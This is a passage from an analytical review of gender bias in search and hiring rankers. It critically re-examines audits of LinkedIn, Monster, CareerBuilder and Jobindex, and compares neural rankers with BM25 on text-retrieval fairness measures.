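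|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indeed | 49.7 / 50.2 | 49.3 / 50.6 | 2.9% | 3.5% |
| Monster | 46.2 / 46.7 | 48.0 / 49.8 | 1.9% | 3.5% |
| CareerBuilder | 38.6 / 40.4 | 41.7 / 42.1 | 4.8% | 3.7% |

Men ranked higher than similar women in all 12 regressions, including the same analyses for the top 1,000. The differences ranged from 0.8% to 4.8%, and 11 were statistically significant. The direction is well established, but the effect is small. Even at the largest estimate, a woman at rank 10 would be only half a place below a similar man, which reduces her exposure by about 2% under logarithmic weights. By comparison, a job title that fully matches the query lowers the rank number by 30% on Indeed and by nearly 60% on the other two sites.

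Group unfairness means that men as a group rank higher than women, regardless of qualifications. *Measuring algorithms in online marketplaces* (Chen, 2017), a dissertation on the same data, reports significant evidence of both kinds of unfairness on all three sites, "almost always to the detriment of female candidates". In the table, men's and women's average ranks differ by less than two places in the top 100. In the top 1,000, men ranked on average 38 places higher on CareerBuilder and 25 places higher on Monster, while women ranked 3 places higher on Indeed. Matching reduced CareerBuilder's gap to less than one place, so differences in the jobs, cities or resumes explained nearly all of it.

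Average ranks give a move from 1 to 2 the same weight as a move from 99 to 100, so Sapiezynski and colleagues reanalysed data from this audit using position weights. They found that 6% of the lists were unfair to women and 3% were unfair to men under every attention curve they considered. The rest were fair under at least one plausible curve. Chance alone should make the two percentages about equal, so the difference also suggests a modest bias against women in a minority of searches.

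In controlled experiments, Chen and colleagues found that the sites did not use a candidate's inferred gender as an explicit input, so the gap must have come from something else in the data.

### How a ranker that ignores gender can favour men

A ranker that doesn't use gender can still use features on which women and men differ. In Monster's results, men in the top 1,000 had slightly more experience relative to others on the same list. Multiplying that difference by the weight of experience in the regression gives men an advantage of about 2.3% in rank. But women's job titles matched the queries better, which gives them an advantage of about 3.5%.

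The regression already accounts for these features, so they don't explain the remaining advantage for men. That advantage probably comes from information the researchers did not measure, such as the full text of resumes or recruiters' past clicks. Whether it is unfair depends on what that information is. Supporters of proportional exposure would accept some advantage if men's resumes described more relevant work, but they would object if the sites had learned from recruiters who preferred men.

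The choice of what to predict can also favour one gender. According to MIT Technology Review's *LinkedIn’s job-matching AI was biased. The company’s solution?* (2021), LinkedIn ranked candidates partly by how likely they were to apply for a job or reply to a recruiter. Men often seek new jobs more aggressively, so the system referred more men than women for open roles. The likelihood of a reply is useful to recruiters, but it doesn't measure ability to do the job. Because sorting keeps only the order of the scores, even a slightly higher estimated chance of a reply can put men above equally qualified women.

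Gender bias may also enter rankings through customer ratings. *Auditing Algorithms @ Northeastern* describes a study of websites for short-term jobs, where women and workers of color appeared lower in the search results. Northeastern University's Algorithm Auditing Research Group suggests that biased customer ratings may be the reason. A ranker can also pick up gender from ordinary words. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) recounts that an internal Amazon recruiting tool learned to penalize resumes containing the word "women's". Removing names and gender labels would not have prevented this.

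### LinkedIn's reordering

LinkedIn responded by using gender explicitly. Its recruiter search retrieves candidates who match the query and then scores them on their qualifications and likelihood of replying. An algorithm called DetGreedy reorders the list before the recruiter sees it. For each gender, it applies the minimum count described earlier, p × k rounded down, and a maximum of p × k rounded up, where p is that gender's share of the retrieved candidates.

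The algorithm fills the list from the top. When one gender is about to fall below its minimum, the algorithm gives the next place to that gender's best remaining candidate. For the six applicants from earlier sections, this produces the alternating list with a man on top, which raises the women's share of exposure from 35.5% to 42.9%. The share stays below 50% because a man comes first in every pair.

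The rule leaves more room for inequality when women are a minority. If 30% of the retrieved candidates are women, a list with women at ranks 4, 7 and 10 satisfies the rule. Women hold 30% of the top 10 places but get only 23% of the exposure. The rule also does not help women whom the first stage did not retrieve, because p comes from the retrieved candidates.

Geyik and colleagues measured the effect with MinSkew@100, which is the logarithm of the worse-off gender's actual share of the top 100 divided by its expected share. The average rose from −0.259 to −0.011, so the worse-off gender went from 77% of its expected share to 99%. LinkedIn reported no harm to its main business measures and applied the algorithm to all recruiter searches.

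This is good evidence that the algorithm did what its designers intended, but the test was easy to pass. DetGreedy keeps any shortfall below one place at every rank, so MinSkew@100 must be close to zero unless one gender is very rare. MinSkew also does not identify which gender was worse off, so the original −0.259 does not show how often it was women.

### The 2025 audit of LinkedIn

Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025), in *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, tested the system without LinkedIn's permission or knowledge. They ran 78 queries from New York State between December 2024 and May 2025 and collected data on about 26,000 candidates. Some queries were plain job titles. Others were detailed searches that a language model wrote from real job advertisements, and the researchers narrowed these until each returned fewer than 1,000 people. They could then retrieve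 each full list and calculate its share of women, which DetGreedy uses as its target.

In nearly all of these lists, women were under-represented in the top 25, the first page of results. The gap shrank quickly further down the list and had almost disappeared by rank 75. Skew for women also rose and fell around ranks 25, 50 and 75, where pages end. Behzad and colleagues suggest that LinkedIn may optimize something at those points, but they could not find out what.

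Behzad and colleagues compared average MinSkew with LinkedIn's figure of −0.011 at ranks 25, 50, 75 and 100, and found it significantly worse at all four. This comparison is too strict for the first page. If 30% of the candidates are women, the ideal number in the top 25 is 7.5, so the closest possible lists have seven or eight. The better of these has a MinSkew of −0.029, which is already worse than LinkedIn's figure. Behzad and colleagues therefore also subtracted the best possible score at each rank, and still found women clearly under-represented at the very top.

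Chance also lowers MinSkew, because MinSkew is always the score of the worse-off gender. With a large pool that is 30% women, a completely random order would have an average MinSkew@25 of about −0.2. A score well below −0.011 is therefore evidence that LinkedIn did not balance the first page as tightly as DetGreedy should, but it does not prove bias against women. The better evidence for bias is that women were underrepresented in nearly every list, since a random order would favour women about as often as men.

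Behzad and colleagues take the shrinking gap as a sign that LinkedIn does reorder results by gender. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because some of the narrowing would happen without any reordering. Any list approaches its overall gender mix as more of it is counted, and six of the eight most complete lists had fewer than 200 people, so the top 75 covered a large part of each. In a random order of 150 people, 30% of them women, the share of women would typically differ from 30% by about 8 percentage points in the top 25 and 4 in the top 75.

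The audit had other limits:

- The researchers used Recruiter Lite, a cheaper version of the product that hides people too distant from the account holder's own network. They left hidden candidates out, so a list that LinkedIn had balanced could look unbalanced to them. Their main analysis of skew used only the 12 lists with less than 1% of candidates missing.
- They inferred gender from first names. The labels agreed with hand labels for 95% of 5,700 profiles, and random errors of this size would usually make a gap look smaller. They are an unlikely cause of a consistent shortfall of women.
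- LinkedIn's spam detection and identity checks prevented them from creating test profiles that differed only in gender. They could measure the gap but could not establish its cause.

The description of DetGreedy also dates from 2019, and LinkedIn may have changed its system since. LinkedIn has described a feature that notifies recruiters when a group is under-represented in their results, but the researchers never saw it.

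Some of the queries ran on five consecutive days, so Behzad and colleagues could test how stable the results were. For each gender, they calculated the share of people in the top k on the first day who were no longer there on a later day. In the top 25 and top 50, this share was about 7 percentage points higher for women than for men. They could not tell whether people had left because they found jobs or because the ranking changed.

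They regard this as a disadvantage for women, since a recruiter who returns to a search is less likely to find the same woman again. But if the number of women in the top 25 stays the same, another woman takes the place of each one who leaves. Researchers who want equally relevant people to share attention recommend this kind of rotation. The instability hurts the women who drop out, but it doesn't by itself reduce the attention women get as a group.

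### Recruiters with and without a recommender

An outside audit shows the list but not what recruiters do with it. Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, has records of both. Its recruiters search more than 180,000 resumes for people to contact about a job, and the site hides candidates' names, photographs and gender. Since 2023, a recommender has also offered recruiters 100 candidates for each job, which they may look through or skip before doing their own search.

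*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 jobs over 27 months. Its measure is the share of available women whom a recruiter or the recommender selected, divided by the same share for men. A ratio of 1 means parity.

| Candidates | Ratio of women's rate to men's |
|---|---|
| Recommender, all 100 | 0.64 |
| Recommender, top places only | 0.70 |
| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the recommendations | 0.81 |
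| Contacted by recruiters who looked at the recommendations | 0.85 |

The number of "top places" for each job is the number of candidates the recruiter contacted, usually 15 to 25. The ratio is higher for these places, so women did better near the top than in the full list of recommendations, the opposite of the pattern on LinkedIn.

Kaya and Bogers conclude from the last two rows that people and the recommender work best together. When recruiters looked at the recommendations, the ratio was 0.79 among the candidates they took from the list and 0.88 among those they later found in their own searches. Kaya and Bogers suggest that seeing the recommendations improved the later searches.

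However, the recruiters chose which recommendations to skip, often because of a job's industry or difficulty, so the two sets of jobs may differ. The recommender's own lists suggest that they do. The ratio for its top places was 0.71 on the jobs where recruiters looked at the recommendations, and the average for all jobs implies a ratio of about 0.68 on the jobs where they didn't. That difference of 0.03 existed before recruiters chose whom to contact, and it is nearly as large as the 0.04 difference in who was contacted. Most of the apparent benefit of combining people and the recommender could therefore come from the choice of jobs.

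The records also show which search results appeared on the recruiters' screens, which measures exposure more directly than position weights do. When recruiters worked alone, the ratio was 0.69 for candidates they saw and 0.81 for those they contacted. Women were therefore about 18% more likely than men to be contacted once a recruiter had seen them. The shortfall came from the search stage, meaning the queries recruiters wrote and the results the keyword search returned.

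Part of that shortfall could reflect the kinds of jobs on offer. The ratio compares the candidates recruiters contacted with everyone in the database, so it would fall below 1 if most vacancies were for electricians and mechanics. Kaya and Bogers therefore compared contacted candidates with the available people in the same job category. Women were still under-represented in 85% of the 87 categories. The ratio was 0.59 for electricians and 0.87 for nurses and midwives, but 1.39 for executives and board members. Differences in qualifications within a category could explain some of these gaps.

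The recommender was trained on candidates' replies to earlier job suggestions. Before September 2021, recruiters could see names and photographs, and Kaya and Bogers think the recommender may have picked up biases from that time. They found no sign that contacting more women made the suggestions less successful. Jobs with a higher ratio had a very slightly higher rate of positive replies.

### Changing the identity on a resume

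Researchers can isolate the effect of gender by changing the identity on a resume and keeping the qualifications the same. Economists have long sent employers matched applications of this kind. Yashwant and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wilson and Caliskan that applied this method to language models that search resumes. The study found many of the gender and race disparities already known from older hiring software.

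Other tests have found bias against men. *JobFair* (2024) had ten language models score resumes and ranked the candidates by score. Seven of the models were significantly biased against men in at least one industry, and the bias was strongest in healthcare. For eight of the ten, the bias did not change with the rest of the resume's content. Models released since then may behave differently.

Yashwant and colleagues, most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, automated the method in 2026. For each of five jobs, language models wrote 100 resumes without a name, age or other personal details, and then nine versions of each resume with different identities. An embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers that can be compared, ranked the resumes by similarity to the job description. Such rankers are typical of application tracking systems, the software employers use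 to manage applications, but this one was an illustration rather than a product in use.

Each of the nine versions raised the average score, by at most 0.0074 on a scale from 0 to 1. Between 84% and 92% of the candidates in the original top 10 stayed there. Of 90 checks, 86 passed, four needed investigation and none failed.

These results provide little evidence about gender bias because none of the nine versions changed gender alone. One, for example, described an older woman with a disability, so nobody can tell which of these traits affected the result. A language model also reduced each resume to fields such as role, skills and education before the ranking, which probably removed most of the information about identity.

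The most serious problem is that each version competed only with resumes of the same version. Suppose a ranker took 0.1 off the score of every woman. Women ranked only against other women would keep the same places. The test of average scores would detect the penalty, but the tests based on rank would not. Measuring how a ranker divides exposure between women and men requires ranking them in the same list.

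### What the law measures

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that evaluate job candidates as high-risk but does not require a specific fairness measure. New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. Under rules the city adopted in 2023, auditors compare the rates at which a tool selects people from each group or, for tools that give scores, the share of each group that scores above the median. The four-fifths rule in US employment guidelines similarly treats a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as a warning sign. None of these comparisons weights results by position. If a recruiter's shortlist contains all six applicants from the earlier example, women and men have the same selection rate, even if all the men rank above the women. If auditors instead compare the shares scoring above the median, the women's rate is zero, although their average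 relevance is only 0.03 lower than the men's.

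## Do neural ranking models show more gender bias than keyword search?

Hiring sites and image search engines rarely disclose how they rank results, so outsiders can't tell how much a neural ranking model contributes to the gaps they find. Text retrieval is easier to study because researchers can run many rankers on the same public documents. The keyword ranker BM25 only matches words, while a neural model may have learned gender associations in training, so one would expect neural models to show more gender bias. A 2020 comparison found that they did. Most later comparisons found that they showed less, largely because these comparisons measure something different.

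### The 2020 comparison

Rekabsaz and Schedl ran their 1,765 non-gendered queries on the 8.8 million passages of MS MARCO and compared BM25 with six neural models. Four of these (KNRM, MatchPyramid, PACRR and ConvKNRM) compare the vectors of the words in the query with those in the passage. The other two are versions of BERT, a pre-trained language model that represents each word according to its context. All six are rerankers, meaning they reorder candidates that a less computationally demanding search, here BM25, has already found.

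The neural models were more accurate than BM25, the keyword search method. On mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, BM25 scored 0.192, ConvKNRM 0.268 and the larger BERT model 0.353. But most of the neural models also returned more male content. The table shows ARaB, which gives the top ranks more weight, and RaB, which doesn't. Positive values mean more male than female content.

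| Ranker | ARaB, term frequency, top 5 | Top 30 | RaB, yes/no, top 5 | Top 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.074 | 0.075 | 0.030 | 0.041 |
| KNRM | 0.088 | 0.086 | 0.037 | 0.041 |
| MatchPyramid | 0.091 | 0.080 | 0.050 | 0.040 |
| PACRR | 0.106 | 0.094 | 0.041 | 0.045 |
| ConvKNRM | 0.055 | 0.078 | 0.039 | 0.049 |
| BERT-Base | 0.104 | 0.097 | 0.059 | 0.055 |
| BERT-Large | 0.108 | 0.090 | 0.057 | 0.052 |

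Two metrics, two ways of scoring a passage, four cutoffs and six neural models give 96 comparisons with BM25. Rekabsaz and Schedl count four exceptions to the pattern of higher bias in the neural models, but their published figures contain seven, of which five are lower than BM25's values and two are equal. ConvKNRM has a lower ARaB at cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 with term-frequency scoring, and MatchPyramid has a lower RaB at a cutoff of 30 with both scoring methods.

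The miscount hardly matters, since the neural models still show more bias in 89 of the 96 comparisons, including all 32 for the two BERT models. But the comparisons use the same queries and overlapping lists, so they are much weaker evidence than 96 separate tests. The study gives no margins of error.

Rekabsaz and Schedl also trained each of the four older models twice, once starting from random word vectors and once from GloVe, a set of word vectors pretrained on large text collections. Starting from GloVe raised bias or left it unchanged in 53 of 64 comparisons. The largest change was 0.020, compared with a gap of about 0.03 between BM25 and the BERT models in the first column of the table.

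### How much the comparison can support

The yes/no version of RaB, which gives the best sense of scale, is the share of passages containing a male word minus the share containing a female word. This difference is 3.0 percentage points in BM25's top 5 passages and 5.9 in BERT-Base's. The bias nearly doubles, but the increase amounts to one passage in about every seven searches. Few users would notice this, though it could add up across millions of searches.

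The queries are also an unusual sample. Rekabsaz and Schedl measured the bias of each query's results under all seven rankers, then took the 500 queries with the most male results and the 500 with the most female results from each ranker. This produced 3,924 distinct queries, which crowd workers sorted into gendered and non-gendered. The 1,765 non-gendered queries that remained are about 3% of the original pool of 55,578.

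They then measured bias with the same rankers that had helped choose the queries. Six of the seven were neural, so a query had more chances to be included because a neural model happened to give lopsided results than because BM25 did. This probably exaggerates how far the neural models' results lean toward one gender on individual queries. Because each model contributed both male-leaning and female-leaning queries, the selection could shift the average in either direction. A random sample of non-gendered queries would have avoided the problem.

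The neural models only reordered BM25's candidates, so the differences must come from the order and not from which passages the search found. BERT-Base also concentrated male content near the top of its results. Its term-frequency RaB falls from 0.106 in the top 5 to 0.092 in the top 30, while BM25's stays at about 0.074. But this design can't show what happens when a neural model searches the whole collection.

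More accurate rankers were not always more biased. BERT-Large was more accurate than BERT-Base but less biased in 14 of 16 comparisons, and ConvKNRM was more accurate than BM25 but had a lower ARaB at three cutoffs. Rekabsaz and Schedl also note that bias and performance did not fully correlate. These results don't fit well with another possible explanation, that good answers simply mention men more often and so any accurate ranker would show more male bias.

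### More neutral passages, but a stronger male lean

A year later, Rekabsaz and colleagues compared BM25 with six neural models on the 215 queries for which they considered gender bias socially problematic. On NFaiRR, which measures the neutrality of each passage, BM25 scored 0.786 and the neural models scored 0.813 to 0.854, all significantly fairer than BM25. On 30 queries from a TREC track, BM25 scored 0.984 and the neural models scored 0.967 to 0.988, with no significant differences.

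The paper attributes BM25's low score on the 215 queries to its noisier results, and a further test gives this some support. Reordering each list to start with the passages that judges had marked as relevant raised BM25's score by 0.023 and those of the two BERT models by 0.006. The relevant passages were therefore more neutral than the ones BM25 had put first. On the TREC queries, the same change lowered every score, so relevant passages are not always more neutral.

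Abolghasemi and colleagues extended the comparison to ten neural models, including five dense retrievers. A dense retriever converts the query and every passage into lists of numbers and searches the whole collection for the closest matches, so it does not depend on BM25's candidates. The table gives the range of fairness scores for each type of ranker, with higher scores being fairer.

| Rankers | NFaiRR, 1,765 queries | TExFAIR, 1,765 queries | NFaiRR, 215 queries | TExFAIR, 215 queries |
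|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.723 | 0.748 | 0.807 | 0.845 |
| Keyword search with learned word weights (2) | 0.772–0.782 | 0.763 | 0.883–0.893 | 0.885 |
| Dense retrievers (5) | 0.788–0.799 | 0.761–0.773 | 0.894–0.915 | 0.896–0.906 |
| Rerankers (3) | 0.770–0.780 | 0.752–0.765 | 0.885–0.890 | 0.881–0.895 |

All 40 neural scores are higher than BM25's, and 39 of the differences are statistically significant. The dense retrievers generally score highest, so neural models can produce more balanced results without BM25's candidates.

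The choice of queries can't explain why these findings contradict those of 2020, because Abolghasemi and colleagues used the same 1,765 queries. The measures can. RaB and ARaB subtract female content from male content, while NFaiRR mainly rewards passages that mention neither gender. A ranker can improve on one measure and get worse on the other, as in this invented example with 100 passages from each of two rankers:

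| | Keyword ranker | Neural ranker |
|---|---|---|
| Passages that mention only men | 16 | 14 |
| Passages that mention only women | 12 | 8 |
| Passages that mention neither | 72 | 78 |
| RaB, yes/no variant | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Average neutrality | 0.72 | 0.78 |

The neural ranker returns fewer passages about either gender, but the number about women falls more. These figures are close to the published scores for BM25 and BERT at a cutoff of 10, so the real rankings may have changed in a similar way, although the studies used different word lists and versions of BERT. Someone who wants neutral answers to neutral questions would prefer the neural ranker, while someone who cares about how often women appear compared with men would prefer the keyword ranker.

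### The same comparison with human labels

All these scores rely on counting gendered words. Mousavian, Aliannejadi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair Rankings*, had crowd workers label passages as male, female or neutral instead. They took 20 random queries from each of the two sets and collected the top 10 passages from BM25 and three rerankers. Their own fairness measure combines neutral content with the gap between the genders:

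CWEx = α × neutral exposure − (1 − α) × |male exposure − female exposure|

The values reported for this score at three settings of α are enough to calculate its two parts. The gap below is the average difference between male and female exposure within a query.

| Ranker | Neutral exposure, 1,765-query set | Gap | Neutral exposure, 215-query set | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 48% | 29 points | 76% | 17 points |
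| BERT | 59% | 26 points | 82% | 8 points |
| MiniLM | 59% | 25 points | 81% | 9 points |
| TinyBERT | 60% | 29 points | 81% | 12 points |

The neural rankers also show more neutral passages, and usually a smaller gap, when people label the passages. Each set has only 20 queries, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference in neutral content agrees with the larger studies.

Mousavian and colleagues also report a much smaller gap between male and female exposure, 3.5 points for BM25 on the 1,765-query set. This figure appears to be the difference between averages over all queries, so male-leaning and female-leaning queries cancel out. If so, a signed average such as RaB misses most of the imbalance that users see in individual searches.

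The labels also show that word counts are a rough measure of bias. When Mousavian and colleagues treated every passage without a perfect neutrality score as biased, they matched the human labels for 78% of passages, compared with 71% if they had called every passage neutral. One passage about a boy who came to a clinic with "his mother" counts as perfectly neutral because it contains both male and female words. The human labels are also imperfect, since the crowd workers agreed with one another only moderately.

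### A repetition with the original measures

Afzali, Velae and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Gender Bias in Retrieval via a Backpack Architecture*, went back to RaB and ARaB and the same 1,765 queries. They retrained the four older neural models and found more bias than BM25's in 62 of 64 comparisons. This is good evidence that the pattern among the older models was not an accident of training. (Their formula subtracts male from female content, but the positive values match the male bias in the original study, so this is probably a misprint.)

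They also tested a ranker built on a language model with 170 million parameters, both with and without a method for reducing bias. Without the method, it was about as biased as BM25. At a cutoff of 10, its term-frequency ARaB was 0.064 and BM25's was 0.063, although its MRR was much higher, at 0.334 compared with BM25's 0.194. Across all cutoffs and measures, its bias was higher than BM25's in seven comparisons, lower in four and equal in five. A neural ranker can therefore be much more accurate than BM25 without the extra male bias, even on the measures first used to detect that bias.

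ConvKNRM's results differed between the two studies. At a cutoff of 10, its ARaB was 0.010 below BM25's in the 2020 study and 0.014 above BM25's in the repetition. BM25's score also fell from 0.076 to 0.063, perhaps because Afzali and colleagues used different BM25 settings. Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 between rankers are therefore too small to generalize from.

### Whether the results follow stereotypes

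An average can hide results that follow the stereotype for each topic, which is what *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* measures. Each word gets a gender score according to its place between typically male and typically female words in a set of word vectors. A query's score is the average over its words, and a result list's score is the average over its documents, with logarithmic position weights. A line fitted across all queries then gives the measure:

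list's gender score = constant + slope × query's gender score

A steeper positive slope means the results follow stereotypes more closely. Even good answers produce some slope, since an answer about osteoporosis, for example, is likely to discuss women. The study therefore uses its perfect engine, which returns only the relevant documents, as the baseline. The perfect engine had a slope of 0.085 on 249 queries and about 528,000 news documents.

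| Ranker | Slope compared with the perfect engine |
|---|---|
| Keyword formulas, including BM25 (BM25 itself +11%) | +4% to +11% |
| MatchPyramid (neural) | +6% |
| DRMM (neural) | +28% |
| Averaged word vectors, three versions | +46% to +84% |

The rankers in the last row average the vectors of all the words in a text and look for documents whose average is close to the query's. They reinforced stereotypes much more than keyword search did. Part of the gap may come from using word vectors both to rank the documents and to measure the bias. When the bias was measured with a different set of vectors, the excess for the highest-scoring ranker fell from 84% to 62%. Counting mentions of women and men separately confirmed the pattern for that ranker.

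However, few people would use these rankers on their own. The 84% ranker had an nDCG of 0.17 for the top 100 documents, compared with 0.42 for DRMM. Of the two trained neural models, MatchPyramid showed slightly less gender bias than BM25, and DRMM showed more. The measure is also noisy for individual queries. It scored "child labor" as one of the most female queries in the collection, probably because "labor" also refers to giving birth. The study did not test BERT or any later model.

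### Sensitivity to gendered words

BM25 adds up scores for the query's words and adjusts for the length of the passage, so replacing "he" with "she" doesn't change a passage's score unless one of those words is in the query. Any imbalance in BM25's results for a non-gendered query must therefore come from which passages contain the query's words.

Gendered wording does affect the scores neural models give. Chen and colleagues used five dense retrievers to score the male, female and neutral versions of the Grep-BiasIR documents. Many documents got nearly the same score in all three versions, but where the scores differed, the male version usually scored higher than the female one. Both gendered versions tended to score lower than the neutral one. If this also holds in ordinary searches, it would produce the pattern in the invented example, with fewer gendered passages overall and fewer about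 women than about men.

In a real collection, such reactions seem to have little effect. Abolghasemi and colleagues measured the overlap between the top results before and after a gender swap, where 1 means identical lists. On the 1,765 queries, the overlap was 0.976 for BM25 and 0.971 to 0.975 for three neural rerankers. On the 215 sensitive queries, it was 0.973 for BM25 and 0.951 to 0.960 for the rerankers. The researchers could not determine whether the neural models' reaction to gender contributes to their more balanced results.

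### Rerankers that reason

Some newer rerankers are language models that write out their reasoning before judging a document. This could help a model notice that a list is one-sided, or lead it to justify a biased choice. *Does Reasoning Make Search More Fair?* (Samuel, Van Durme and Yang, 2026) compared three such rerankers with three that don't reason, using the Wikipedia articles from TREC's 2022 fair ranking track. Each model reordered the top 500 results of several first-stage searches.

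Fairness hardly varied between models. Over the top 10 results, AWRF, which compares each group's share of exposure with a target, stayed between 0.33 and 0.35, while relevance, measured by nDCG, ranged from 0.25 to 1.00. Samuel and colleagues conclude that reasoning neither improves nor harms fairness. The first-stage searches were also similar. On the same reworded queries, AWRF was 0.336 for BM25 and 0.347 for a dense retriever.

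These results are weak evidence about gender. The AWRF score combines gender with seven other attributes, and ten articles can cover only a few of the track's millions of combined groups, so every list scores low. The statistical test also counted two rankings as equivalent if their scores differed by less than 0.05. All the published scores lie within 0.02 of one another, so the test was easy to pass.

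Samuel and colleagues report a score for gender alone in one experiment, in which the rerankers started from a list of mostly relevant articles. That score is TREC's product of AWRF and nDCG, so dividing it by nDCG gives an estimate of fairness alone.

| Ranking | Reasons? | AWRF × nDCG, gender | nDCG | Estimated AWRF, gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting list | – | 0.868 | 0.886 | 0.98 |
| RankLLaMA | No | 0.808 | 0.825 | 0.98 |
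| RankZephyr | No | 0.901 | 0.972 | 0.93 |
| MonoT5 | No | 0.901 | 1.000 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3-Reranker | Yes | 0.891 | 0.923 | 0.97 |
| Rank1 | Yes | 0.936 | 0.996 | 0.94 |
| ReasonRank | Yes | 0.926 | 1.000 | 0.93 |

Samuel and colleagues describe the reasoning models as slightly fairer on individual attributes, but much of that advantage comes from their higher nDCG. The estimates for gender alone overlap, at 0.93 to 0.97 with reasoning and 0.90 to 0.98 without. Based on these estimates, most rerankers also seem to have moved the gender mix away from its target, which isn't visible in the combined score. AWRF doesn't show which gender lost exposure, and the published figures have no margins of error, so this apparent shift is only a reason to investigate further.

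None of these rerankers was trained to be fair, and none of the prompts mentioned fairness. The largest has 8 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the much larger language models available in late 2026. The published tests also don't include a large comparison of such models with BM25 on gender alone.

### Comparing text, image and resume search

Studies of the three kinds of search count different things and compare them with different baselines.

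| Search | Unit | Usual baseline | Typical finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Passages with gendered words | Equal male and female content | 3 to 6 points more passages with male words than with female words in the top 5 |
| Images | People shown | Women's share of the workforce | Women's share 4 to 8 points too low |
| Resumes | Candidates | Candidates with similar listed qualifications | Men's rank numbers 1% to 5% lower |

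The gaps for text and images are measured in different units, so their similar size is a coincidence. Women's 42.5% share of the images in the study of 685 occupations would be a gap of 15 points under the formula used for text. The two still wouldn't be comparable after this conversion, because almost every image in the occupation studies shows a person, while most MS MARCO passages don't mention either gender. The resume figures measure how far a candidate moves in a list, and they can't be converted into shares without knowing the women's and men's positions in it.

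The direction of the findings is easier to compare. Studies in all three fields have found results that favour men on average, although this depends on the baseline and there are exceptions in each field. Researchers could also compare the size of the ranking's effect by measuring each list against a random order of its own candidates, which means dividing women's share of exposure by their share of the candidates. They can do this for text, where they have the whole collection, and for some nearly complete lists retrieved in the 2025 audit of LinkedIn. For images, outsiders can only do this with the results an engine shows, so they would miss any bias in how it chose them.

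Neural and keyword search are harder to compare beyond text because both must work on the same candidates. The closest example is the Danish job portal Jobindex, where the ratio of women's rate to men's was nearly the same in the keyword search (0.69) and in the top places of the recommender (0.70). But the recruiters wrote their own queries, so the 0.69 reflects their choices as well as the keyword search.

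## Where the gender bias of neural rankers comes from

A neural ranker could pick up gender bias from the documents it searches, the human relevance judgements it trains on, the pre-trained language model inside it, or the queries people write. The remedy depends on the source, since a company can collect new judgements more easily than it can change what is on the web.

### The document collection

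The documents in a collection can bias search results regardless of the ranker. Rekabsaz and colleagues give the extreme example of a collection in which every document about nurses refers to them as women, so any ranker would return female-leaning results for a search about nurses.

BM25 can be used to estimate how much of the bias comes from the documents, because gendered words outside the query don't affect its scores. In the 2020 comparison, the male lean (ARaB) of its top 5 passages was about 70% as large as that of the two BERT models, so that much of the lean was present even with a ranker that has learned nothing about gender. The estimate is rough because BERT may have moved different passages to the top for reasons unrelated to gender.

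How much the documents contribute to the bias also depends on the topic. For the 30 TREC queries, random orders of BM25's top 200 passages would have an NFaiRR of 0.987, higher than for the 215 sensitive queries, and the rankers' scores were also close to 1. When nearly all the candidates are neutral, a ranker has few non-neutral passages to place near the top.

### The relevance judgements

Most neural rankers learn from examples in which people have marked the passages that answer a query. If those people prefer passages that fit stereotypes, the ranker can learn that preference, and doing so will raise its score on accuracy tests based on the same judgements.

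In *Exploring Gender Biases in Information Retrieval Relevance Judgement Datasets* (2021), Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues looked for stereotypes in the passages that judges had marked as relevant in MS MARCO. They trained a classifier to recognise female, male and neutral queries, and it was 86% accurate. Of 51,827 queries, it labelled 1,405 as female, 2,222 as male and 48,200 as neutral. They took 1,405 queries of each kind and analysed the relevant passages with a program that measures psychological characteristics of a text.

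Passages for female queries expressed more anxiety and sadness, while those for male queries expressed more anger. Passages for male queries also used more language about power and achievement, and those for female queries used more about reward and avoiding risk. Bigdeli and colleagues argue that unbiased judgements should show no significant differences of this kind.

That standard is too demanding, because the two sets of queries cover different topics. If more of the female queries concern pregnancy or illness, their relevant passages will mention anxiety more often even if the judges are unbiased. A better test would compare the passages that judges accepted and rejected for the same query. The differences also come from queries that mention a gender, whereas most studies of ranker bias use queries that don't.

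In *Do Perceived Gender Biases in Retrieval Results Affect Relevance Judgements?*, Krieg, Parada-Cabaleiro and colleagues (2022) tested relevance judges directly, using texts from Grep-BiasIR that differ only in gendered words. For each of six queries, 50 US crowd workers rated the female and male versions of a relevant and an irrelevant document on a scale from 0 to 3.

| Topic of query | Expected stereotype | Relevant text, female / male version | Irrelevant text, female / male version |
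|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Female | 0.96 / 1.02 | 0.70 / 1.00 |
| Career | Male | 1.62 / 1.74 | 0.44 / 0.70 |
| Child care | Female | 1.74 / 1.64 | 0.62 / 0.72 |
| Cognitive capabilities | Male | 1.70 / 1.88 | 0.40 / 0.52 |
| Domestic work | Female | 2.10 / 1.76 | 0.64 / 0.84 |
| Physical capabilities | Male | 1.38 / 1.48 | 0.98 / 1.30 |

Among the relevant texts, the version that fits the stereotype scored higher for five of the six queries, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The difference for domestic work came closest to significance (p = 0.053). The female version of that text mentions a "housewife" and the male version a "houseman", an unusual word that may by itself have put judges off.

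The only significant difference (p = 0.048) goes against the expected stereotype. For a query about plus sizes, judges gave a higher score to an irrelevant text about underweight men than to the same text about women. If the 12 comparisons were independent, the probability of at least one significant result by chance would be 46%. Krieg and colleagues admit that their sample is too small for reliable conclusions, but they still conclude that biased texts influence judges, which their data do not establish.

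The table also shows that the male version scored higher for all six irrelevant texts, by 0.22 points on average, while the relevant texts show almost no overall difference. The study did not set out to test this pattern. Judges may be slightly more lenient toward texts about men whatever the topic, but testing that would require a new and larger sample.

Changing the judgements and retraining the ranker gives more direct evidence. *De-Biasing Relevance Judgements for Fair Ranking* (Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2023) balances the training data with matched pairs of queries, so that rankers are trained on comparable queries about each gender. The paper presents this as a way to reduce gender bias significantly without changing the training objective.

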